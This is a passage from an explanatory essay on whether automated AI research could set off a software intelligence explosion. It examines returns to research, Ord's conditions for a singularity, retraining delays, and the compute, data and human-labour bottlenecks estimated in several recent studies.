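They then lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing power every year in the period all the historical evidence comes from. Some of the progress that seems to come from extra researchers may have come from extra chips. They conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is fairly likely if AI automates the research, but that nobody can be confident either way. That seems about right, since the threshold is near the middle of the range.

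### The trouble with counting researchers

Anson Ho, who produced the 2024 estimates with two co-authors, has since criticised them. In 2025 he and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that the inputs to research are especially badly measured.

Counting papers in a single field misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and computer vision researchers did much of the work on them. Counting only the staff and chips of leading companies has the same problem, because these companies also use ideas from universities. Adding all of computer vision to the count for language models wouldn't fix this, because most of that work has nothing to do with language.

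These errors don't all bias the estimate of r in the same direction. Research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

Research output is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses assumed software progress was slower than it was, which would make their estimates of r too low. But it also says that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help most at large scale. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on finding more of them.

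Ho and Whitfill also measured input using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since late 2022. They gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight, to match its estimated share of research spending. On this measure, inputs grew slightly faster than algorithmic efficiency, and r was just under 1. In a simple model where computing power stays fixed, only the remaining third of the input can grow with the AI workforce, and the effective value of r falls to about 0.3.

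More fundamentally, the equation may not apply to such a sudden change. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while automation could multiply the workforce by thousands within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much research can be done at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

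Ho and Whitfill therefore want more experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find. It could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Because better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress, it could also measure the gains from data and algorithms separately.

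Running an experiment is a better plan than collecting more historical averages because it can hold computing power fixed, which has never happened historically. The experiment would still be expensive. Testing an algorithm at the largest scale requires as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

### What a simulation adds

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company fully automates its AI research, to estimate how large and how fast a software intelligence explosion would be. They suppose that the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the company's computing power fixed and assume that no one slows the process down for safety checks or legal reasons.

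The simulation uses Jones's equation with two changes. The first is that research input combines labour with computing power for experiments:

research input = labour^α × compute^(1 − α)

The exponent α is the share of software progress that comes from labour, which the paper sets at about 0.5. With computing power fixed, doubling labour therefore raises the research input by only about 41 per cent. The paper's version of r is λα/β, which is already reduced to account for limited experiments. The formula assumes that labour can partly make up for a lack of chips, which is disputed. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but two versions of their model gave opposite answers.

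The second change is a limit on how good software can get. Each doubling of the software's level reduces r by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at the limit. So even a run that begins with accelerating progress must eventually slow down and stop.

The authors assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, and that it accounted for half of all AI progress. They then run the simulation many times, drawing four other numbers at random from these ranges:

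| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the moment of automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra parallel researchers (λ × α) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They give about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years would. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress happening within four months at about 40 and 10 per cent. They don't expect thirty years of progress in a single year without a major change in how AI works.

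In a run with the middle values, the first doubling takes about 11 days, and each of the next few takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. Progress starts to slow once software has completed a sixth of the doublings possible before it reaches its limit. Most of the speed-up comes from a sudden jump at the start, followed by a mild acceleration and then a long slowdown.

The headline probabilities also depend surprisingly little on the feedback loop. Software supplied half of past progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year takes six years of software progress. If software advanced at a constant speed after automation, it would need to be at least six times as fast as before, and the assumed range for the initial speed-up gives a 60 per cent chance of that. Ten years of overall progress in one year would need a speed-up of at least twenty times, which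 has a 17 per cent chance. The simulation, which includes the feedback loop, gives 57 and 18 per cent before rounding, so the runs in which the loop speeds progress up seem roughly to offset those in which it slows progress down.

The initial speed-up therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence for its size is mostly opinion. In one survey, five researchers guessed that such automation would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. Their average answer corresponds to software progress about 10 times faster, and other methods gave about 15, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious central estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

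### How much of the estimate is judgement?

The middle value for r comes from a similar mixture of data and guesswork. It begins with the computer vision estimate and passes through five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Training gains also make AI more capable | doubled | 2.8 |
| Further gains come after training | multiplied by 1.45 | about 4 |
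| Computing power for experiments stops growing | cut by a quarter | about 3 |
| Researchers can't try algorithms on ever larger computers | multiplied by 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limit by 2030 | reduced by 0.5 | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments address a real problem, but their sizes could easily be different. The final value of r would be about 1.0 if the first adjustment used the factor of 1.7 from machine-learning experiments, and 1.5 if it used the factor of 2.5 from human productivity. It would be about 0.5 if fixed computing power cut r by two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, instead of by a quarter.

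The stated 60 per cent chance that progress will accelerate after automation follows from the range chosen for r. That range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, or from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58 per cent of the probability therefore lies above 1, the level r must exceed for progress to accelerate. An equally wide range centred on 0.9 would have given a 45 per cent chance.

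Estimates of how far software can improve before it reaches its limit are even more speculative. The authors estimate that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then list ways software could learn more efficiently than a brain, such as using better data or having copies share what they know directly. Multiplying their high guesses gives an improvement of about a hundred trillion times. They think this is too high and might count some gains twice, so they divide it by 10,000.

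Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn against trusting the exact numbers, and let readers enter their own values on a website. Their results hardly changed when they allowed for the time needed to retrain each new model. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 per cent when they let AI speed up research gradually before full automation, probably because they also chose more favourable values for r and for the distance to the limit.

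They say that both variations support the same broad conclusion. That is fair for the chance of three years of progress in one year, which barely moved, but less convincing for the chance of ten years of progress in one year, which nearly doubled. The simulation helps show which assumptions matter, but its probabilities shouldn't be treated as measurements.

The most direct way to replace these guesses is to measure how much each new model speeds up research inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt in September 2026, and their estimate was below the threshold but rising.

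## How short can one round of improvement become?

In Jones's equation, each improvement in AI starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to finish work such as a training run or a batch of chips before the better AI system can do any research. Vinge expected machines to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". How short each round can get determines whether growth could reach infinity and how many rounds fit into a few decades.

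### Steps and smooth curves

Ord points out that feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also happens in rounds. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a smooth equation describes the noise well. A round of AI research can last months, in which case a smooth equation may give the wrong answer.

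Suppose an AI system scores 2 on some measure, and each successor takes a year to build and has the square of the previous score. The scores after one, two, three and four years are 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and the average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to 6, 3 and then 1.5. The score is still finite at every date, because only a limited number of one-year rounds can finish before then and each adds a finite amount. A fixed generation time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity, however large the finite gain per round. Doubling times also shrink under the smooth equation Ȧ = kA², but there the score becomes infinite on a definite date, so shrinking doubling times alone don't show that a singularity is coming.

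### Ord's two conditions

Ord writes Tₙ for the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ for the gain in capability that it brings. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total (ΣTₙ is finite). He calls this the Zeno condition, because it lets infinitely many steps finish in a limited time.
2. The gains add up without limit (ΣΔAₙ goes to infinity). He calls this the boundlessness condition.

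| Condition | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths have a finite total | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months, and so on: 24 months in all | 12, 6, 4, 3 months, and so on (12 ÷ n): no finite total |
| Gains add up without limit | 1, 1, 1, 1, and so on | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, and so on: never more than 2 |

In the failing series, the length of each round does shrink towards zero, but too slowly. Ten rounds take 35 months, a thousand take 90, and a million take 173. The total grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds can be finished by any given date.

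The gains don't need to grow at all, so a mathematical singularity depends mainly on shortening the rounds. Meeting one condition by a huge margin doesn't help with the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A, but there is no singularity because the rounds shrink only as 1/n. Another example does reach a singularity, even though the nth round adds only 1/n to capability, because its rounds shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

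If the first round in both examples takes a year and capability starts at 1, the loop without a singularity goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. The loop with a singularity reaches about 70 after fifty years and becomes infinite after just over a hundred. Over the next few decades, the first loop is far more worrying. Ord's theorem is a good reason to distrust forecasts of infinity, but it is little help in judging how dramatic growth could be before then.

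The theorem also limits what we can learn from measurements. The two series of round lengths in the table both begin with 12 and 6 months, but only one passes. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. He suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, because how far and how fast these are falling is useful evidence.

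### Two years, then one, then a half

The speed explosion that Chalmers described, in which faster computers also speed up the AI systems that design them, goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's simplified version, the doublings of computer speed take:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

The lengths have a finite total and speed grows without limit, so the example meets both of Ord's conditions.

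Solomonoff's own model was slower, and its speed depended on how much people spent on machines. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only human computer scientists work on it, and every two years once machines have doubled the size of that community. If each year's spending could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, his equations reach infinity in under five years. They take about 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and more than 21 years with a hundredth.

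He expected the hardware for the 11-year case to be affordable around 2025, but was much less sure when the software would exist. He regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold. To illustrate this, he imagined relativity, cars, aeroplanes, lasers, computers and the other major advances of the previous hundred years all arriving in a single year.

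In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. He assumed that computers create knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows only exponentially. But if knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers, total power grows as the square of knowledge, and in the equations knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time.

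Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used the rule Ȧ = Aᵖ, under which A becomes infinite in a finite time for any p above 1, and showed that the date depends heavily on p. If A starts out growing at 100 per cent a year, it becomes infinite after one year when p is 2, ten years when p is 1.1, and a hundred years when p is 1.01.

These models assume that machines do the research. If people do it, faster computers may hardly shorten the rounds. Yudkowsky guessed in the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers might have cut the doubling time of Moore's law from eighteen months to seventeen.

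### What a minimum length does

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An AI agent could redesign its own scaffold every few seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, the improvements will probably soon run out. Physics also sets some limits. Computation is still far from its maximum possible speed, according to Sandberg (2018), but communication and sensing have already reached theirs.

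Suppose no round in Solomonoff's series can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, a total of 45 months. After that, every doubling takes three months, so capability grows 16-fold a year. This growth is exponential and very fast, but it never reaches a singularity. The table shows the effect of other minimum lengths.

| Shortest possible round | Growth once rounds reach that length | Months to 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Months to 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
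|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | keeps accelerating | just under 48 | just under 48 |
| 1 month | about 4,000-fold a year | 52 | 62 |
| 3 months | 16-fold a year | 63 | 93 |
| 12 months | 2-fold a year | 132 | 252 |
| 24 months (rounds never shorten) | 1.4-fold a year | 240 | 480 |

If each round takes at least three months, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, but a thousandfold gain is delayed by only 15 months. A one-year minimum delays it by seven years. So whether the minimum is closer to a month or a year matters more than whether one exists.

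Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases, which he numbers from zero:

- Phase 0: people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
- Phase 2: rounds stop getting shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
- Phase 3: capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

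In the three-month example, phase 1 lasts 45 months. A forecaster who fitted a curve to those months would expect the curve to reach infinity three months later, even though the acceleration was ending.

The phases depend on each round multiplying capability by about the same factor, which Ord finds plausible but does not claim to know. If each round instead added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly after phase 1. If each round multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, as in the squaring example, progress would keep accelerating even if rounds stayed the same length.

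Research could be dangerously fast even if it didn't keep accelerating. Under the constant tenfold speed-up that Ord warns about, a company's six-month lead over its rival would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Safety work might not speed up nearly as much, and laws and public debate probably wouldn't.

### Software, chips and factories

Real rounds last from seconds to decades. Forethought gives rough delays for the software loop and the two hardware loops, as of early 2025.

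In the software loop, some improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts or a new scaffold, take as little as a day to build and test. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, takes about three months for a leading model. If changes after pretraining stop bringing much benefit, the time needed to train a new model will determine how long each round takes.

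In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Factories can start making a new design within weeks if it doesn't need new equipment. Judging by how fast sales of AI chips have grown, making as many new chips as there are old ones takes about a year. A company would need fewer if it reserved the new ones for its most important training runs. More fundamental changes can take decades, and Ord's example is finding a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest details on today's chips.

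A chip factory takes years to build, and this sets the pace of the chip production loop. Faster construction is conceivable, since fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their number of brains, in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and a factory that makes general-purpose chips may be much harder to copy than a fly.

These loops could produce three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three loops, including robots that build the factories. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives rough odds that progress would speed up under each, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

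| Type of explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that its newest loop accelerates alone | Chance that its loops accelerate together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months | 50% | 50% |
| AI-technology | about a year | 65% | 75% |
| Full-stack | years | 80% | 90% |

The slowest loop, in which robots build factories that make more robots, is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, as long as raw materials don't run short, and any improvement in the robots would add to that growth. Software progress may not scale this way, because twice as many researchers may find fewer than twice as many ideas.

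Davidson and colleagues combine the loops by adding up their returns to research (r). If software and chip technology each have an r of 0.6, neither loop can sustain acceleration alone, but together they pass the threshold of 1. But this method ignores delays. A loop that takes years to complete contributes almost nothing in its first few months, however strong it eventually becomes.

The order in which software, chip design and manufacturing speed up therefore matters as much as the likelihood that each does. Researchers at Forethought find it plausible that a burst of software progress could make AI about a thousand times more efficient and then fade, after which further progress would depend on new chips and factories. They also consider a gradual case, in which improvements in software and chip design are not enough and progress accelerates only once robots build factories. In a third,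 rapid case, software progress goes so far that it also shortens the hardware delays. In the first two cases, AI far beyond human ability would arrive only after long delays and extensive industrial construction.

### Does retraining block the software loop?

A better training method is of little use to AI researchers until someone trains a model with it. If every new model needs a three-month training run, each round of the software loop seems to take at least three months, however fast the AI researchers think. For example, if a round is nine months of research followed by three months of training, making the research instantaneous would make the round only four times faster.

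Eth and Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a laboratory can use gains in efficiency to shorten its training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, it could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. The present length of a run is also partly a choice, and if models went out of date within weeks, it would make sense to finish sooner with a slightly worse one. Eth and Davidson still regard retraining as an open question, because sustaining progress might rule out ever shorter runs.

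In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much the need for shorter training runs would slow acceleration. On his central assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To make a whole round twice as fast, the laboratory must also halve its training time, which requires one further doubling of efficiency. So the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

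The penalty from retraining is larger the faster progress would otherwise accelerate. If one software doubling would have been enough to double the pace, retraining means two are needed. Acceleration was much gentler in the middle run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, where each doubling took only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. At that rate the pace would double after roughly 20 doublings, and needing one more would hardly matter.

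This calculation assumes that laboratories shorten their training runs gradually as AI takes over the research. Davidson also modelled a more sudden change, in which software is already improving about ten times as fast as today but training runs are still long. The table shows how many months his model takes to reach infinity.

| | 4.3 software doublings to double the pace | 3 doublings | 1.5 doublings |
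|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining needed | 8 | 5 | 1.3 |
| First training run takes 30 days | 16 | 10 | 3.2 |
| First training run takes 100 days | 27 | 16 | 4.6 |

In this version, retraining doubles or triples the time a software explosion takes. Davidson concludes that an explosion that begins with three-month training runs is unlikely to finish in under ten months. He leaves out improvements made after training, which could shorten that time.

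His answer depends on being able to spread a training run over more chips at once. Training is a long series of small adjustments to the model, each starting from the result of the one before, so at some point extra chips stop making it faster. Cutting a run from three months to one day would also use up a 90-fold gain in efficiency that could otherwise have made the model more capable. The mathematical model in the table reaches infinity only because it treats retraining as continuous, with no minimum length. If each retraining took even one day, Ord's theorem would rule out reaching infinity.

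Davidson's argument shows that retraining is a weak objection to a period of accelerating progress. Rounds can get much shorter before they reach a minimum, and nobody has identified a reason for that minimum to be as long as today's three months. Retraining is a much better objection to the idea that an AI system could go from human level to far beyond it over a weekend.

### How many rounds fit into thirty years?

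The next table compares these loops with human generations, with each round kept at its present length. The last column shows how much each round would have to raise capability for a thousandfold increase in thirty years. The ten seconds for a scaffold, four years for a factory and twenty years for a new printing method are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Loop | One round | Rounds in 30 years | Gain needed per round |
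|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning an agent's scaffold | 10 seconds | about 95 million | almost nothing |
| A quick change after training | 1 day | about 11,000 | 0.06% |
| Pretraining a leading model | 3 months | 120 | 6% |
| Research and training for a new leading model | 1–2 years | 15–30 | 26–58% |
| Making as many new chips as there are old ones | 1 year | 30 | 26% |
| Building a chip factory | 4 years | 7 | 170% |
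| Developing a new way to print chips | 20 years | 1 | a thousandfold |
| Human generation | 27 years | 1 | a thousandfold |

(The one to two years for a new leading model is Davidson's figure for the usual gap between major releases as of early 2025.)

The top two rows are probably the least important, although they look the most explosive. Quick changes to an otherwise fixed model are likely to run out long before the eleven-thousandth change. The rows for pretraining and new models matter more. A gain of 6 per cent every three months, or 58 per cent every two years, is modest by the standards of recent AI progress, in which training efficiency alone has doubled about every eight months. Sustaining such gains for thirty years is the difficult part, especially if the supply of chips stops growing.

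Improvement through human generations would be much slower. Even if a very effective enhancement method were available today, the first enhanced children would just be starting their research careers in thirty years. By the time the first of them had children, a laboratory doing consecutive three-month training runs would have completed 108.

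## Could computing power, data or human judgement hold the loop back?

A three-month round brings little progress if the researchers spend most of it waiting for machines. In the simplest form of Jones's equation, a growing workforce produces more research with no other input. In practice, AI researchers, whether people or programs, also need chips for experiments and data for training, and someone has to judge which results are worth pursuing. If any of these fails to keep up with the workforce, it can slow the whole loop.

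### A thousand more researchers, the same machines

Suppose a laboratory hires a thousand more researchers but buys no more computers. If every idea needs a full-sized experiment, the new researchers have to wait for the machines and progress is no faster. If careful thought can replace experiments, they can find bugs in advance, work out which ideas would fail, and save the machines for the best ideas.

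The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here it is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory would raise its ratio of computing power to staff if staff became 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The usual formula for combining computing power K and labour L, with equal weights, is:

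research effort = [½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes √(K × L). The table shows how research effort grows as the laboratory adds researchers, with K fixed at 1 and L rising from 1.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 15 | 273 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
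| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu worked out how σ affects a loop in which AI supplies the labour and computing power stays fixed. If σ is above 1, progress keeps speeding up whenever the returns to research, r, are above 1, just as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep speeding up only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, a fixed team of humans would also make progress faster and faster without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

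The border at σ = 1 matters less in practice than it may seem, because the ceiling on research effort depends heavily on how far below 1 the true value lies. With σ at 0.89, the ceiling is about 273 times the starting level, compared with only twice the starting level at 0.5.

### What company records show

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's ratio of computing power to staff with the relative price of the two. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research spending. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that computing power and staff are strong substitutes.

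The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. The input is then the number of these experiments a company can afford. Models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with staff. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which extra researchers add nothing.

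The records can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first version. But if that version were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely.

A bigger problem is that they had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of full-sized experiments each company could run, which is the input that the second version is about. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments.

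Even the first result is fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That moves the estimate from substitutes to complements, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. Using only the years from 2020 gives 1.49. The case that matters is a company whose research staff grows a thousandfold while its chips stay the same. None of the records comes from such a company, so any of these values might not hold there.

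Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap survey that would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the inputs are complements. Managers could only guess, but their guesses would address the relevant question.

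### Making experiments go further

One of the three main replies to the worry about experiments is that researchers can use smaller ones. If results from a run a thousandth of the full size reliably carry over, the same machines can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second version and find that it doesn't change the condition for an explosion if the factor stays fixed. It raises the ceiling once, and to keep raising it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

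Researchers can also choose their experiments better. Suppose one experiment in fifty leads to an improvement. A researcher who could reject half of the failures in advance would get nearly twice as many improvements from the same machines, and one with perfect foresight would get fifty times as many. Gains beyond that would have to come from learning more from each experiment.

The third reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training, and therefore for experiments. This holds if the laboratory keeps testing models of the same ability. But if it uses the savings to train more capable models, an experiment at the new frontier takes as much computing power as one at the old frontier did.

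Together these replies make it unlikely that a shortage of experiments would stop an acceleration at the very beginning, but they give much less reason to think that a shortage would not stop it later.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Fixed computing power might also make the discoveries less valuable. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

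The researchers first took a small modern model and replaced its components one at a time with older ones. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7-fold, but the improvements combined gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even after adding published estimates for inventions the researchers didn't test, the total at small scale was under a hundredfold.

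They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. Most didn't, but one large gain did. It came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level.

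Extrapolating to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level the trend among notable models had reached in 2023, suggests that the switch to an early Transformer raises efficiency by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only twentyfold, or about 30 per cent a year.

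The figures for 2023 are extrapolated a very long way, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. These figures also fall short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or many small inventions might account for the difference. But the main finding depends only on the direction of the trend, which is clear in the experiments.

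"Algorithmic progress" can appear without any new algorithms. Suppose a company trains Transformers of the same design every year, each with more computing power. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but the design is no improvement on the previous year's Transformer. If the company's computing power stopped growing, the measured progress would stop too.

Estimates of r based on past efficiency gains may therefore be too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. It would also find it harder to discover an advance as important as the Transformer, because an invention that helps most at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

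Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. With fewer chips, they would have had little reason to look for algorithms they couldn't use or even test. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for ways to make better use of small training runs, as many university laboratories already do.

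This argument is plausible, but it replaces historical evidence with a prediction about what researchers would find in a different search. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly distinguishes what researchers can easily measure from what they ultimately want to know, which is what would happen if total computing power stayed constant.

### Is the progress really in the data?

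Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most algorithmic progress to better training data. If he is right, past progress is better evidence of how quickly AI researchers could produce better data than of how quickly they could find better algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared improvements in data with improvements in models from 2019 onwards. Their old data was about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer collections draw on the whole Internet, and some use a trained program to predict which pages will help a model most. One reading of the results, which Patel and Han call naive, is that better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

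Other evidence points to a smaller effect from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. The makers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Both figures are far below the gains of thousands of times that some estimates attribute to algorithms, although data and algorithms may increase each other's effects.

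Some of these gains will be hard to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web pages probably gives a one-time boost, since even the best filter can only select from what people have written. They are more hopeful about the data used after pretraining, such as practice problems, because laboratories can pay for more of it and AI systems could help produce it.

Data and algorithms can depend on each other. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Millidge argues that the method began to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed some of the time. He counts this as both a data breakthrough and an algorithmic one, and sees signs that new algorithms have recently been contributing more.

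AI might also need millions of worked examples from every profession, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this and other obstacles would slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating. AI research is a favourable case because a laboratory can record its own work and run many of its own tests. Collecting examples of nursing or construction would take much longer.

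### The work that only people can do

Human labour could be a bottleneck even in a laboratory where AI does most of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. He finds that research can accelerate with fixed chips and staff only if AI improves in two ways. It must need less computing power to run, so that the same chips support a larger AI workforce, and it must learn to do the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Efficiency gains alone would leave research held up by the human tasks, while broader abilities alone would spread the same AI workforce across more tasks.

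How much the need for human labour slows research also depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks with unlimited labour, but all tasks must be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0), research can be at most ten times as productive as with people alone. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times.

He uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. The horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. His central estimate is that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. He also allows for the part of the horizon's growth that came from increasing computing power.

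The result is a score for each kind of improvement, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep speeding up:

| Improvement | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over human tasks | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| AI becomes cheaper to run | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both scores were above 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that running costs were the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of them. On these figures, a shortage of human labour is the smaller concern.

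There are two reasons to be cautious about Tadepalli's model. First, it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it can't test the bottlenecks that Whitfill and Wu or Gundlach's group studied. Second, his main evidence on running costs is that the computing power needed to reach a given score on a science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a similar trend mostly to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a more capable one. Someone has to train the more capable model first, so this trend may also depend on a growing supply of chips.

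His estimate for human tasks assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. Research judgement may not fit this pattern. An experienced scientist might need five minutes to see that a project is hopeless, while an AI system that can write software for days might continue it for a month.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems do research best where a computer can check the answer. In tests that Cunningham and colleagues review, leading models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of code, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. In four attempts at fully autonomous research, other investigators found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

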